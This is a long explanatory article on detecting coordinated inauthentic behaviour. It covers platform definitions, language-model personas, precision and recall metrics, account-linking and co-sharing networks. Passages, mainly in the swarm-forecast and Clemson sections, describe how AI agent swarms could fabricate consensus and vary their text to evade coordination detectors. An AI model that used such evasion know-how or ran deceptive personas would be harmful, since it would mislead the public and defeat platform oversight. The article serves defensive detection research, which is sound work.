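# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour when AI can generate convincing personas

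## What coordinated inauthentic behaviour is and what language models change

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) means accounts working together while deceiving others about who runs them or whether they are independent of one another. Typically, it is a covert influence operation in which an organisation sets up dozens or thousands of accounts, gives each an invented identity (a persona), and uses them to push a political line or make a minority opinion look popular. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, while acting against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had exploited the platform around the 2016 US presidential election. Research grew quickly afterwards, and *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers on coordination on social media.

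Most of the detection methods in that literature look for accounts that behave too much alike. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, weaken some of those methods by making it easy for each account to write differently. How many methods they weaken, and by how much, is an empirical question.

### The definition

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy page for Facebook and Instagram, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic "assets" (accounts, Pages, groups) controlled by the same person or people, who aim to deceive Meta or its users or to escape enforcement of other rules. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is an especially sophisticated form in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Meta calls it foreign interference if the operators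 are in a different country from their audience.

Meta has changed its definition several times. The 2018 version covered people or pages that worked together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. The 2019 version made fake accounts central. A later version added that the operators must "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since deleted that condition, so a network with no political aim could qualify under the current text, although Meta's security overview page still describes CIB as an effort to manipulate public debate. The policy sets no threshold for "sophisticated", so much depends on the judgement of Meta's investigators.

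Other platforms use different criteria. Mannocci and colleagues cite Spamouflage, a propaganda effort against the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement that ran across several sites. Google and Twitter both reported takedowns, each under its own label. Reddit considered the content low-quality and one-sided but did not treat it as a breach of its rules.

### Coordinated, inauthentic, or both

Coordination and inauthenticity can occur separately. If a trade union asks its members to post the same hashtag at noon under their own names, their posts are tightly coordinated but deceive nobody. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sock-puppet (a false identity that someone operates in secret) posting daily political satire. The person running it deceives readers about who the author is, but there is no group. Meta's definition of CIB requires a network,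 so it excludes a lone fake account, though the account may break other rules.

In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up. They inflated the expected attendance and left the organisers with rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said his company would not have acted on this as CIB, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

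Harder cases are both coordinated and inauthentic but still look harmless. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Arab Spring participants who concealed their identities to avoid government surveillance, which they class as inauthentic but harmless coordination. Malkamäki and colleagues would dispute the label "inauthentic" because withholding a name is different from pretending to be somebody else. The distinction seems right but is difficult to apply from outside, since a protester with an invented name and an operator's persona can have identical profiles.

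Coordination is easier to detect than inauthenticity because coordinated actions leave records, whereas authenticity depends on facts about the people behind the accounts, which they may be hiding. Detecting coordination is therefore not enough to identify CIB. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers mostly estimate inauthenticity with a bot score, which measures how automated an account looks, and that this can wrongly flag bots that openly declare themselves and miss paid trolls, who use no automation.

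### Why platforms judge groups of accounts

Influence operations deceive people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are, and no single post contains that information. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained why the company did not rely on removing false posts. Most of what these operations share "isn't provably false", he wrote, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from an authentic source.

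Checking each account separately to see whether it is a bot also fell short, because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of simulated influence operations on Telegram, gives this as the reason researchers turned to the relations between accounts. Operators can also replace any account they lose, so Meta takes down whole networks at once. It has reported more than 200 such takedowns since 2017, a count that also includes cyber espionage and harassment networks.

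### Scripted bots, human-run accounts and model-driven personas

A scripted bot follows fixed rules, such as reposting whatever a certain account posts or answering a keyword with one of ten stock sentences. It costs almost nothing to run and repeats itself. A human-run fake account has an employee who can write a plausible post and argue back when challenged, but employees are slow and need wages. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds that such teams could coordinate but could not easily appear as many different ordinary people over long periods.

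A persona driven by a language model removes much of that trade-off. The operator supplies a description of the invented person, and software passes it to the model together with the conversation to be answered. What comes back differs from a script in several ways:

- The wording varies. A hundred requests for the same claim can yield a hundred different sentences.
- The model translates, and can put an argument into local idiom rather than textbook prose.
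- It can hold a steady voice, so that a gruff retired fisherman stays gruff.
- It replies to what the other person actually wrote.
- With software that stores earlier posts and feeds them back, the persona has a memory and need not contradict last month's story about its children.

Readers are poor at spotting AI-generated text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites accuracy of 50 to 52% for people trying to tell it from human text, which is barely better than guessing. The evidence on automated detectors is mixed. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed work from 2019 to 2024 and found detection accuracy above 98% on some benchmarks, but evasion rates of up to 29.6% for bots with language models in other experiments. These figures come from different tests, so both can be correct, but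 neither is much of a guide to how detectors would perform on an unfamiliar operation.

The types also overlap. Olejnik and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which real people use their own accounts to post material that a central organiser has shaped with AI. Even a perfect test for fake accounts would miss this, because the accounts are real.

### Five families of signals

A signal is a measurable trace that separates coordinated accounts from others. The signals in use fall roughly into five families, and text generation affects some more than others.

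- Account records cover the devices and network addresses behind an account, its creation date and any identity check it passed. Text generation leaves these alone, because the operator still has to register and log in from somewhere.
- Shared items are links, hashtags, images or reposts that two accounts have in common. A new sentence around a link does not change the link, so there is no direct effect here either.
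- Timing is about whether accounts act together more often than chance would allow. A model that only writes text does not decide when a post goes out, though the software around it may.
- Meaning and style cover what the posts argue and how they are phrased. This is the family that text generation hits hardest: exact copies disappear first, while similarity of meaning may last as long as the accounts argue for the same thing.
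- Conduct over time covers how an account replies, whether its biography stays consistent and how its interests develop. Text generation touches this directly too, since sustained conversation is what scripts could not do.

*TeleTwin* is more pessimistic about the older signals. Researchers once caught spam networks because many accounts pushed the same content into a trending topic at the same moment, and *TeleTwin* classes this among the surface signals that language models make easy to avoid. That is true of the wording, but accounts that want to make a hashtag trend still have to post it in large numbers within a short period, however they word their posts. An operator could avoid the signal by not trying to make hashtags trend, but would then lose the effect of trending.

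The larger worry is systems in which the model also chooses what to do and when. Mannocci and colleagues write that the effect of generative AI on online coordination is still unknown.

### The swarm forecast

The best-known prediction appears in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which 22 researchers in computer science, psychology, political science and neighbouring fields published in *Science* in January. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

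Their central prediction is that such swarms will fabricate consensus. The agents would map the communities on a platform and join several that have little contact with one another. In each, they would promote the same narrative in that community's style and like one another's posts. People who hear the same view from apparently unconnected strangers tend to treat the agreement as evidence. This is normally sensible, because the average of many judgements is informative when people reached them independently. The agents in a swarm only appear independent, so readers give their agreement more weight than it deserves, and some of them repeat the view under their own names.

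Detectors look for activity so similar across accounts that the accounts are statistically unlikely to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied posting rhythms and context-appropriate slang to get past older detectors.

Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways to harm conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to show how costly and slow human operators are, limits that AI can help overcome. A sceptic could equally conclude that the main obstacle was reaching people who did not already agree, in which case cheaper and better text would help only somewhat.

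The forecast is best treated as at least three claims that could fail separately: that agents can coordinate while looking independent to detectors, that real operators will run them this way, and that the resulting false consensus will change minds. Researchers can test the first claim by inserting synthetic accounts into data. Evidence on the second has to come from AI-assisted operations that platforms and AI companies have caught. Simulations provide limited evidence on the third. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports that adding 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated discussion raised the share of "against" positions by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism, but the audience was also simulated. Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the *Science* paper, ran simulations with up to 100,000 agents and compared each run with a matched run without operators.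 They state that the difference does not estimate real-world persuasion.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, proposes measuring the degree to which a swarm shows persistence of identity, coordination, adaptation and division of tasks. That would make the forecast easier to test, since an operation could score high on persistent identities and low on adaptation.

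Schroeder and colleagues want defences to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they do not expect to prevent them entirely. Their first proposal is continuous monitoring for statistically anomalous coordination, with public audits. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But they also warn that governments could use badly designed mandates as a political weapon.

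For users, the article suggests optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts with a high swarm score, though a swarm could try to manipulate these shields through false reports. Simulated swarms would stress-test the detectors. Stronger proof of identity would make each persona harder to create, but many people lack documents and dissidents need anonymity. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified incident reports. Other measures would reduce the financial incentive, for instance by discounting synthetic engagement when platforms share revenue. The article also proposes defensive AI agents that send out clearly labelled counter-messages, but describes this as perhaps the most perilous of its proposals, since a government could use the same tool against its critics. It reports no trial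 of any of these measures.

### How to measure a detector

Testing a detector requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which accounts belong to an operation or to a synthetic campaign that researchers have inserted. Mannocci and colleagues found that ground truth is scarce. Some researchers use the archives that platforms publish after takedowns, which contain only the operations that someone caught. Others create the coordinated accounts themselves, so they know every label, but the accounts may not resemble those in real operations.

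Suppose a dataset has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are coordinated, and a detector flags 150.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 70 | 9,830 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are truly coordinated, here 80 of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of coordinated accounts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every account.

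The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that the detector wrongly flags, here 70 of 9,900, or 0.7%. Even at this low rate, almost half of the flagged accounts are ordinary, because ordinary accounts far outnumber inauthentic ones.

AUC (area under the curve) applies to detectors that give each account a score instead of a yes or no. It is the share of all pairs of one coordinated and one ordinary account (990,000 pairs in this dataset) in which the coordinated account has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on how rare coordinated accounts are, which makes it convenient for comparing studies but can mislead anyone who has to act on the flags. If only 10 of the 10,000 accounts were coordinated, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would find 8 of them and flag about 71 ordinary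 accounts. Its AUC could stay the same while its precision fell from 53% to about 10%.

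## Account records, devices and identity checks

A platform starts collecting evidence about an account before its owner posts anything. At registration it records the time, an email address or phone number, details of the phone or browser, and an IP address, which identifies the network connection. Later it records log-in times, changes of device and, if the owner buys advertising, a payment card. Outside researchers see almost none of this. They have the profile, the posts and, on some platforms, the creation date. *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* therefore uses creation dates to look for bursts of registrations.

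### From weak links to a cluster

Two accounts that log in from the same IP address may be unrelated, since a university or mobile carrier can put thousands of people behind one address. If the accounts also registered within the same ten minutes and have used the same phone, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. A relatedness score measures how strongly these shared details suggest that two accounts are connected.

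Platforms keep their formulas secret, but a standard method gives each shared trait a likelihood ratio. This is the rate at which pairs of accounts under common control share the trait, divided by the rate at which unrelated pairs share it. Multiplying the prior odds of common control by each ratio gives the new odds. With invented numbers:

| Evidence about the pair | Likelihood ratio | Odds of common control |
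|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Same IP address | 50 | 1 to 20,000 |
| Registered within ten minutes of each other | 100 | 1 to 200 |
| Same phone | 10,000 | 50 to 1 |

Odds of 50 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. Neither the address nor the registration time was nearly conclusive on its own, but with the phone alone, the odds would have been 1 to 100.

The multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent within each class of pair, related and unrelated, and often they are not. For example, two sisters who share a tablet also share a home connection and may have signed up on the same evening, so all three matches have one innocent cause. A classifier trained on pairs that a platform's investigators have already judged can learn these correlations, but it will also learn the investigators' mistakes.

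The next step is to turn pairs of accounts into groups. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to score, so a practical system scores only pairs that share something fairly rare, such as a device or a payment card. It links any two accounts whose score passes a threshold. The simplest method puts all accounts connected by a chain of links into one cluster, but a single bad link can then merge two large groups. For example, if A and B share a phone, and B and C once used the same internet café, A and C end up in the same cluster with nothing in common. Requiring each member to have links to several others reduces these mergers but misses accounts that an operator has kept mostly separate.

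Even a correctly identified cluster shows only that the same person or group controls the accounts. Forty restaurant pages run by one marketing agency would cluster very tightly. Showing deception or abuse takes other evidence, usually the accounts' conduct or what they post.

### Google's cluster termination system

Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS) has this two-part design. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) presents it as a defence for video platforms against "AI slop", mass-produced synthetic video uploaded by coordinated groups of channels. S-CTS targets spam and scams, so the results apply only partly to political influence operations.

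One component, the Coordinated Bot-Net Detector, groups channels that a single actor or script probably controls. It uses infrastructure signals, API access patterns, event timing and metadata associated with generative AI, but Mathur and colleagues describe these inputs only broadly and publish no weights or thresholds. The other component, the Synthetic Pattern Classifier, scores content. A cluster becomes a candidate for termination when the bot-net detector assigns it high confidence and its channels also carry similar material that the classifier has tagged as synthetic.

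The language model sits in the content classifier and has no described role in linking accounts. It works in two stages:

1. A first stage condenses a channel's video frames, audio and transcripts into a short text summary. It also takes in how fast the channel uploads and how soon after creation it began.
2. A language model (the paper's example is Gemini 2.0 Flash) judges the channel from that summary. High scores trigger automatic enforcement, and clearly acceptable channels get automatic approval. Human reviewers take the ambiguous cases.

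Google adapts the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights without changing the rest of the model, and with software that searches for better prompts. Both methods should make the model quick to update when a new video generator appears. Mathur and colleagues concede that they have few results for recent generators such as Sora and Kling, because large labelled datasets are scarce.

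Automatic enforcement reached 95% precision and 83% recall for synthetic narrated stories. For sexual material, precision was also 95% but recall was 68%, so the automatic step missed about a third of violating cases. Precision was lower for some automatic approvals. For shock and gore, which the paper files under child safety, it was 72%, so 28% of what the system approved should not have passed.

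These figures are all for the content classifier. The paper reports no separate precision or recall for the bot-net detector, so it is weak evidence of how well account records identify an operator. *The Synthetic Gap*, which describes a companion Google system that automates the investigation of suspicious clusters, states that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps".

Two online abstracts of the S-CTS paper give different headline results. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system deployed on a "major Online Video Platform", where it terminated 50,000 clusters comprising 130,000 channels in six months and saved about 83 hours of human review. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week, in which the system had a false-positive rate below 0.05%, routed 74% of cases automatically and saved more than 1,100 hours of review a week. The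 full text by Mathur and colleagues contains neither set of totals, but reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned.

The deployed system's totals average 2.6 channels per cluster, so most clusters must have been tiny, far smaller than a network of several hundred personas. The false-positive rate would mean at most about eight wrongly flagged channels in a weekly batch, but it applies to channels that were already candidates. An overturn rate is a poor substitute for a false-positive rate because it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested or noticed. Every version of these figures comes from Google itself. Outlook Respawn (2026) raised the concern that terminating whole clusters could hit legitimate creators and media companies with several channels, and the published figures don't show how often this happens.

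### The Clemson method

Researchers outside the platforms have to work with public traits. A group at Clemson University tested how far those go in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), published in *EPJ Data Science*. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) had released an earlier version under the same title. The method is unsupervised, meaning that nobody tells it which accounts are fake. It starts from five weak flags on Twitter accounts:

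- an unverified profile with no description;
- an unverified profile with fewer than 100 tweets;
- a tweet of more than six words that several accounts have posted more than ten times in all, word for word;
- posting through software other than Twitter's own main apps;
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day.

Plenty of real people never write a biography, so a flag alone is weak evidence that an account is fake. Smith and colleagues therefore treat each hashtag as a rough stand-in for a narrative and select the 40 whose users are flagged at an unusually high rate. The ranking accounts for the number of users, so a hashtag with 100 flagged users out of 200 ranks as more suspicious than one with one out of two.

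The model then assumes that each account belongs to one of four hidden groups. One group is large and close to average, and represents everybody who is not coordinating. The other three are small and may have unusual traits. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an account belongs to each group:

P(group | flags, hashtags) ∝ P(flags, hashtags | group) × P(group)

The method estimates which accounts belong to each group and the group's typical traits together, because neither is known in advance. It uses variational inference, an approximation fast enough for millions of accounts.

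Smith and colleagues give rates for a Chinese operation on Xinjiang that show how combining traits helps to identify coordinated accounts. Of the operation's accounts, 98% had an empty profile, against 21% of other accounts, and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, against 12%. Coordinated accounts made up about 0.3% of the dataset, so an account with an empty profile has about a 1.4% chance of being coordinated. If it also uses #xinjiang, the chance is about 10%, assuming that the two traits are independent within each group. The hashtag #unhumanrightscouncil distinguished the operation's accounts far better, because only 0.003% of other accounts used it. Together with an empty profile, it raises the probability to about 97%. But only 6% of the operation's accounts used it, so a detector that relied on it would miss the other 94%.

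For the test, Smith and colleagues mixed tweets from five operations that Twitter had identified into the much larger body of tweets on the same topic. They measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the detector loosens its threshold until it finds every coordinated account. Random guessing would score the share of accounts that were coordinated, here 0.3% or less.

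| Topic and operator | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both | Both, with true labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 (two Chinese operations) | about 1,300 | 450,000 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong, 2020 (China) | 2,100 | 970,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US election debates, 2020 (Iran) | 59 | 110,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
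| Black Lives Matter, 2016 (Russia) | 121 | 69,800 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the upper limit for this kind of model. The method came close to it on the two Chinese topics and fell well short on the other two. A score of 0.13 is still 76 times better than chance and would save an analyst a great deal of reading, but suspending accounts on that basis would be reckless. The choice of hashtags mattered a lot. When Smith and colleagues used the most frequent hashtags instead of the suspicious ones, the Xinjiang score fell to 0.015, below what the flags had achieved alone. The journal version adds a comparison in which the method did much better than two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics.

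Results also varied between runs, so the scores are averages over 20 runs per topic, or 40 for Black Lives Matter. One run separated the two Xinjiang operations and found all 89 accounts in the smaller one without a false positive. Smith and colleagues chose that run by hand because it detected both operations, so it shows how the method performs in a favourable case.

A bigger doubt is whether the method would work against operations that use language models. All five test cases date from 2016 to 2021, and two of the five flags depend on text. An operator can now use a model to write a biography for every persona and reword each post instead of repeating it. Nearly all the accounts in the Xinjiang operation above had empty profiles, so a similar network today could easily remove one of its clearest markers. The method can use other flags, but someone would have to find good ones.

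### What text generation leaves alone, and what weakens the records

The records that platforms hold privately do not have this problem, since a persona's operator still has to register an account and log in from somewhere, however well the persona writes. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) similarly states that behavioural and technical detection is designed to work "regardless of how convincing their AI-generated content has become", but Meta gives no detection rate to show whether it does. The company adds that its advantage is unlikely to last indefinitely. It has not yet seen operators make extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own.

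Language models might even strengthen these signals in some operations. Fifty employees working from home would normally use fifty phones and fifty internet connections, whereas one operator running fifty personas through a model has to pay to make the accounts look separate or leave them linked by shared devices and connections.

Several things weaken account records, and none of them requires AI. One is the use of accounts that someone else created, perhaps years earlier. Old accounts look more ordinary than new ones, and their registration details lead back to the supplier rather than the user. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes they were probably stock to be used later as ready-aged accounts. Meta reported them as part of its work on fraud and does not tie them to any influence operation. Mass production leaves its own patterns,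 however, and Meta caught most of these accounts while they were dormant. When an account changes hands, its records can also show a sudden change of device and country.

A virtual private network (VPN) or proxy replaces a user's visible IP address with one that many strangers share. In the relatedness score, this moves the likelihood ratio for a shared address towards 1, the value at which sharing an address is no evidence that two accounts are related. Treating VPN use as suspicious in itself would penalise everyone who uses one for privacy or to get around censorship.

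Coordination among human workers is harder to detect. According to Meta, influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. Freelancers who use their own phones may share no infrastructure. In "cyborg propaganda", where real people post an organiser's material, the only connection may be a message or payment sent outside the platform.

### Counting fake accounts

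Meta's totals for fake accounts indicate the scale at which account records have to work. Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that recent quarterly totals ranged from 687 million, in the second quarter of 2025, to 1.4 billion, in the last quarter of 2024. PPC Land reported that VAB, an advertising trade body, added up Meta's figures for 2025 and got 3.5 billion.

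Very few of these accounts are connected to influence operations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that many belong to financially motivated spam campaigns, and that the count includes personal profiles for businesses and pets. By comparison, Meta gave the committee a list of six CIB networks from its report on the first half of 2026. Together, they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts.

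The totals are also a poor guide to whether detection is improving. An attack by a careless spammer would raise them, and a better filter at sign-up would lower them because the totals exclude the millions of registrations that Meta blocks every day.

Meta also told the committee that its systems had found 99.9% of the fourth quarter's fake accounts before any user reported them. This percentage covers only accounts that Meta acted on, so a persona that neither Meta nor its users notice does not lower it. Facebook (2019) argued that the most important measure was prevalence, the proportion of active accounts that are fake. Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

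Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at around 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, meaning about 9% of enforcement actions were mistaken. This is an overall average, and the precision for fake accounts alone could be quite different.

### Phone and identity checks

Platforms can also make accounts more expensive to obtain. If an account costs c and the platform removes a fraction q of new fakes before they become useful, the operator pays c ÷ (1 − q) for each one that survives. If accounts cost $1 and the platform removes 90% of them, each usable account costs $10. A check that raises the price to $3 raises that to $30, so the effects of price and detection multiply. The increase would matter to a spammer who needs a million accounts, but it might not matter to a government that wants two hundred good personas.

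Phone verification is the most familiar check. The platform sends a one-time code to a number, the user types it in, and the platform can then limit how many accounts use that number. This proves only that the user controlled the number at that moment. Numbers can also be bought in bulk, so the check adds to the cost of an account more than it establishes identity. It can cause problems for honest users too, because families may share a phone and carriers reissue old numbers, so a new customer can inherit the previous holder's record. Where the law requires identification to buy a SIM card, authorities can use a number to trace an anonymous account to a legal name.

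Identity verification requires a document, often with a live photograph to compare against it. Passing this check costs an operator more because each account needs a person or a forged or stolen identity. Meta is expanding verification for advertisers and, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, wants verified advertisers to account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Because the target is based on revenue, Meta could meet it while many small advertisers remain unverified. This matters because some influence operations use advertising. The Russian operation Doppelganger, for example, ran a high-volume advertising campaign on Meta's platforms.

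The check can fail by accepting a real person who is fronting for someone else, or by rejecting a real person whose documents are missing or do not match their appearance. Ordinary users also give up much more privacy than they would with a phone number, because the platform or a contractor learns who is behind each pseudonym, and a leak or a court order can reveal it.

### X's public location label

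In November 2025 X made public the country or region where an account is based, which users can see by tapping the sign-up date on a profile. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) concluded that the label relies mainly on the IP address, and that X checks addresses against a list of known VPNs and proxies to warn readers when a location may be wrong. Government accounts with a grey verification mark are exempt.

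Within days, the digital investigator Benjamin Strick found that several accounts presenting themselves as Trump-supporting American women appeared to be in Thailand (Axios, 2025). Some of those accounts soon disappeared. Axios also reported that a fan page for Ivanka Trump had a connection to the Nigerian app store. Fortune (2025) cautioned that no evidence linked the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments. A foreign location shows only that someone's claim to be in Ohio is probably false, and the person may just want money from engagement.

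The label was also wrong for some accounts. Fortune found that it placed the YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. According to Social Media Today, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an outdated method of estimating location. He said the country of creation was also wrong for some older accounts, particularly those whose owners had signed up through a VPN. X's disclaimer warns that travel can change the result too. X has not published an error rate for the label.

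X made some concessions to privacy. It updates locations on a delayed, randomised schedule, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*. Users can also choose to show a continent instead of a country, according to Panda Security's *To what extent can users hide their location at X?* A pseudonymous critic in an authoritarian state may still not want "based in" that state on their profile, and using a VPN adds a warning that makes them look evasive.

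Experts in an NBC News report cited by Android Central warned that such labels can backfire. This could happen if an operator obtains the expected country label, by disguising a location or hiring someone local, and readers then take it as a sign of honesty. Operations aimed at a domestic audience may need no disguise, because their true location is the plausible one.

### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential is meant to show that an account belongs to a distinct human being without showing which one. The difficulty is to stop a person from registering a thousand times while keeping their accounts untraceable. In a typical design:

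1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, by means of a document, a biometric scan such as an iris image, or people who vouch for them.
2. The applicant's device creates a secret number, and the issuer signs a credential tied to it.
3. On joining a platform, the device combines the secret with the platform's name in a one-way function. The output is always the same for that platform and different for every other.
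4. A zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else) convinces the platform that the output comes from a validly signed credential.

The platform can then limit each person to one account or another fixed number. Two platforms cannot match their users by comparing these outputs. If each person may have three accounts, an operation with 300 personas needs 100 credentials.

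Much of the error arises at enrolment. A biometric issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already on file, so small error rates add up. With a false-match rate of one in a billion and 100 million people enrolled, a newcomer would have roughly a 10% chance of being falsely matched with a stranger, and so of being wrongly refused unless there is a further check. Requiring a closer match before refusing anyone would reduce these errors but let more people enrol twice. Document-based schemes exclude people without documents and rely on governments to issue documents honestly, since a state could print credentials for its own operatives.

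The cryptography protects privacy only after enrolment. The issuer may still hold a database of iris scans or passport details, and a badly designed scheme could let the issuer and platforms work together to trace individual users. A strict limit of one account per person would also hurt people who have good reason to keep separate identities, such as a teacher who does not want pupils to find her posts about her illness.

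The credential also doesn't control what happens after log-in. Its holder can sell it, rent it out, or let a language model run the account. Poor people in particular might sell theirs for very little. Permanent bans make losing a credential a serious setback, because the holder cannot easily get another, but they also require the platform to be very sure of its case before it bans anyone.

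## Linking accounts through shared links, hashtags and reposts

Device and log-in records stay inside the platform, but anyone who can collect public posts can see which links and hashtags an account has used and which posts it has reposted. Researchers use this data to build a coordination network, a graph that connects two accounts if they have shared the same items unusually often. *Setting the clock* (2026) notes that the accounts need not follow or reply to each other. An operator therefore cannot hide a group merely by keeping its members from interacting.

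### The standard pipeline

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure for building such a network. One of their case studies looked at 11,669 Twitter accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria and a target of disinformation campaigns. It went as follows:

1. Record who acted on what. The researchers start from a guess about the operation's behaviour, here that its accounts repost the same tweets. They list each account's retweets and drop accounts with fewer than ten, which offer too little to compare.
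2. Build a two-sided graph. Accounts are on one side and tweets on the other, and a line joins each account to every tweet it reposted.
3. Down-weight popular items. A tweet that half the accounts reposted counts for much less than one that only a handful did.
4. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts. Each account becomes a list of numbers, one per tweet. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they match in every proportion.
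5. Keep the strongest ties. In this study, these were the top 0.5%.
6. Extract groups. Pacheco and colleagues took every set of accounts that the remaining ties connected, directly or through a chain. Other researchers use community detection, which looks for parts of the graph with many ties inside and few leading out.

Pacheco and colleagues highlight two groups in this network, one that reposted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that reposted messages against them. The graph cannot show whether either group was deceiving anyone, and they recommend that people inspect the groups by hand.

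They also estimated precision by hand. In the White Helmets case it was high almost by definition, because they treated any accounts that reposted many of the same tweets as suspicious. They had no list of the operation's true members, so they could not measure recall.

### Why rare items count for more

If 600 of 1,000 accounts share a link, that link connects 179,700 pairs of accounts, or 36% of all possible pairs, while a link shared by three accounts connects only three pairs. Without a correction, the pairs connected by popular links would far outnumber the rest.

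The usual correction is inverse document frequency, which gives less weight to items that many accounts used. If n of N accounts used an item, its weight is ln(N/n). Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by three gets ln(1000/3) = 5.81 and a link shared by 600 gets ln(1000/600) = 0.51. An account's entry for an item is the item's weight multiplied by the number of times the account used it.

Suppose that accounts A, B and C each share three links, once each. A and B both share the rare link, and A and C both share the popular one. Each of their other links had ten sharers, for a weight of 4.61, and only one of A, B and C shared it.

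| Account | Link with 3 sharers | Link with 600 sharers | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.81 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| B | 5.81 | – | 4.61 and 4.61 |
| C | – | 0.51 | 4.61 and 4.61 |

If every link counted equally, A would be exactly as similar to B as to C, with a cosine of 0.33 in both cases. With the weights:

- A and B: 5.81² ÷ (7.43 × 8.73) = 0.52
- A and C: 0.51² ÷ (7.43 × 6.53) = 0.005

Each number in brackets is the length of an account's list, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Any cutoff between 0.005 and 0.52 links A to B and leaves out C.

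The exact formula varies. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses ln(1 + N/n), which would give the popular link a weight of 0.98 and raise the similarity of A and C to about 0.02, still far below that of A and B.

Item weights do not help with accounts that have shared very little. If two accounts each shared only the popular link, their lists are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1 however small the link's weight. This is one reason the first step requires at least ten retweets.

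Very active accounts cause the opposite problem, because they overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues simulated equally active accounts that picked items at random. The median similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts, each with a similarity of about 0.74. This was well above what chance would produce for the less active pair, but below the chance median for the more active pair. A single cutoff therefore tends to flag heavy users, so Silva and colleagues compare each pair's similarity with the level expected by chance for that pair.

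Minimum-activity rules can also exclude many of an operation's accounts. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine labelled operations, using reposts, hashtags and links. To be included, an account needed at least ten posts of one of these types and ten different items that at least ten accounts had used. Only about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts qualified, including just 227 of the 2,519 in one Iranian operation.

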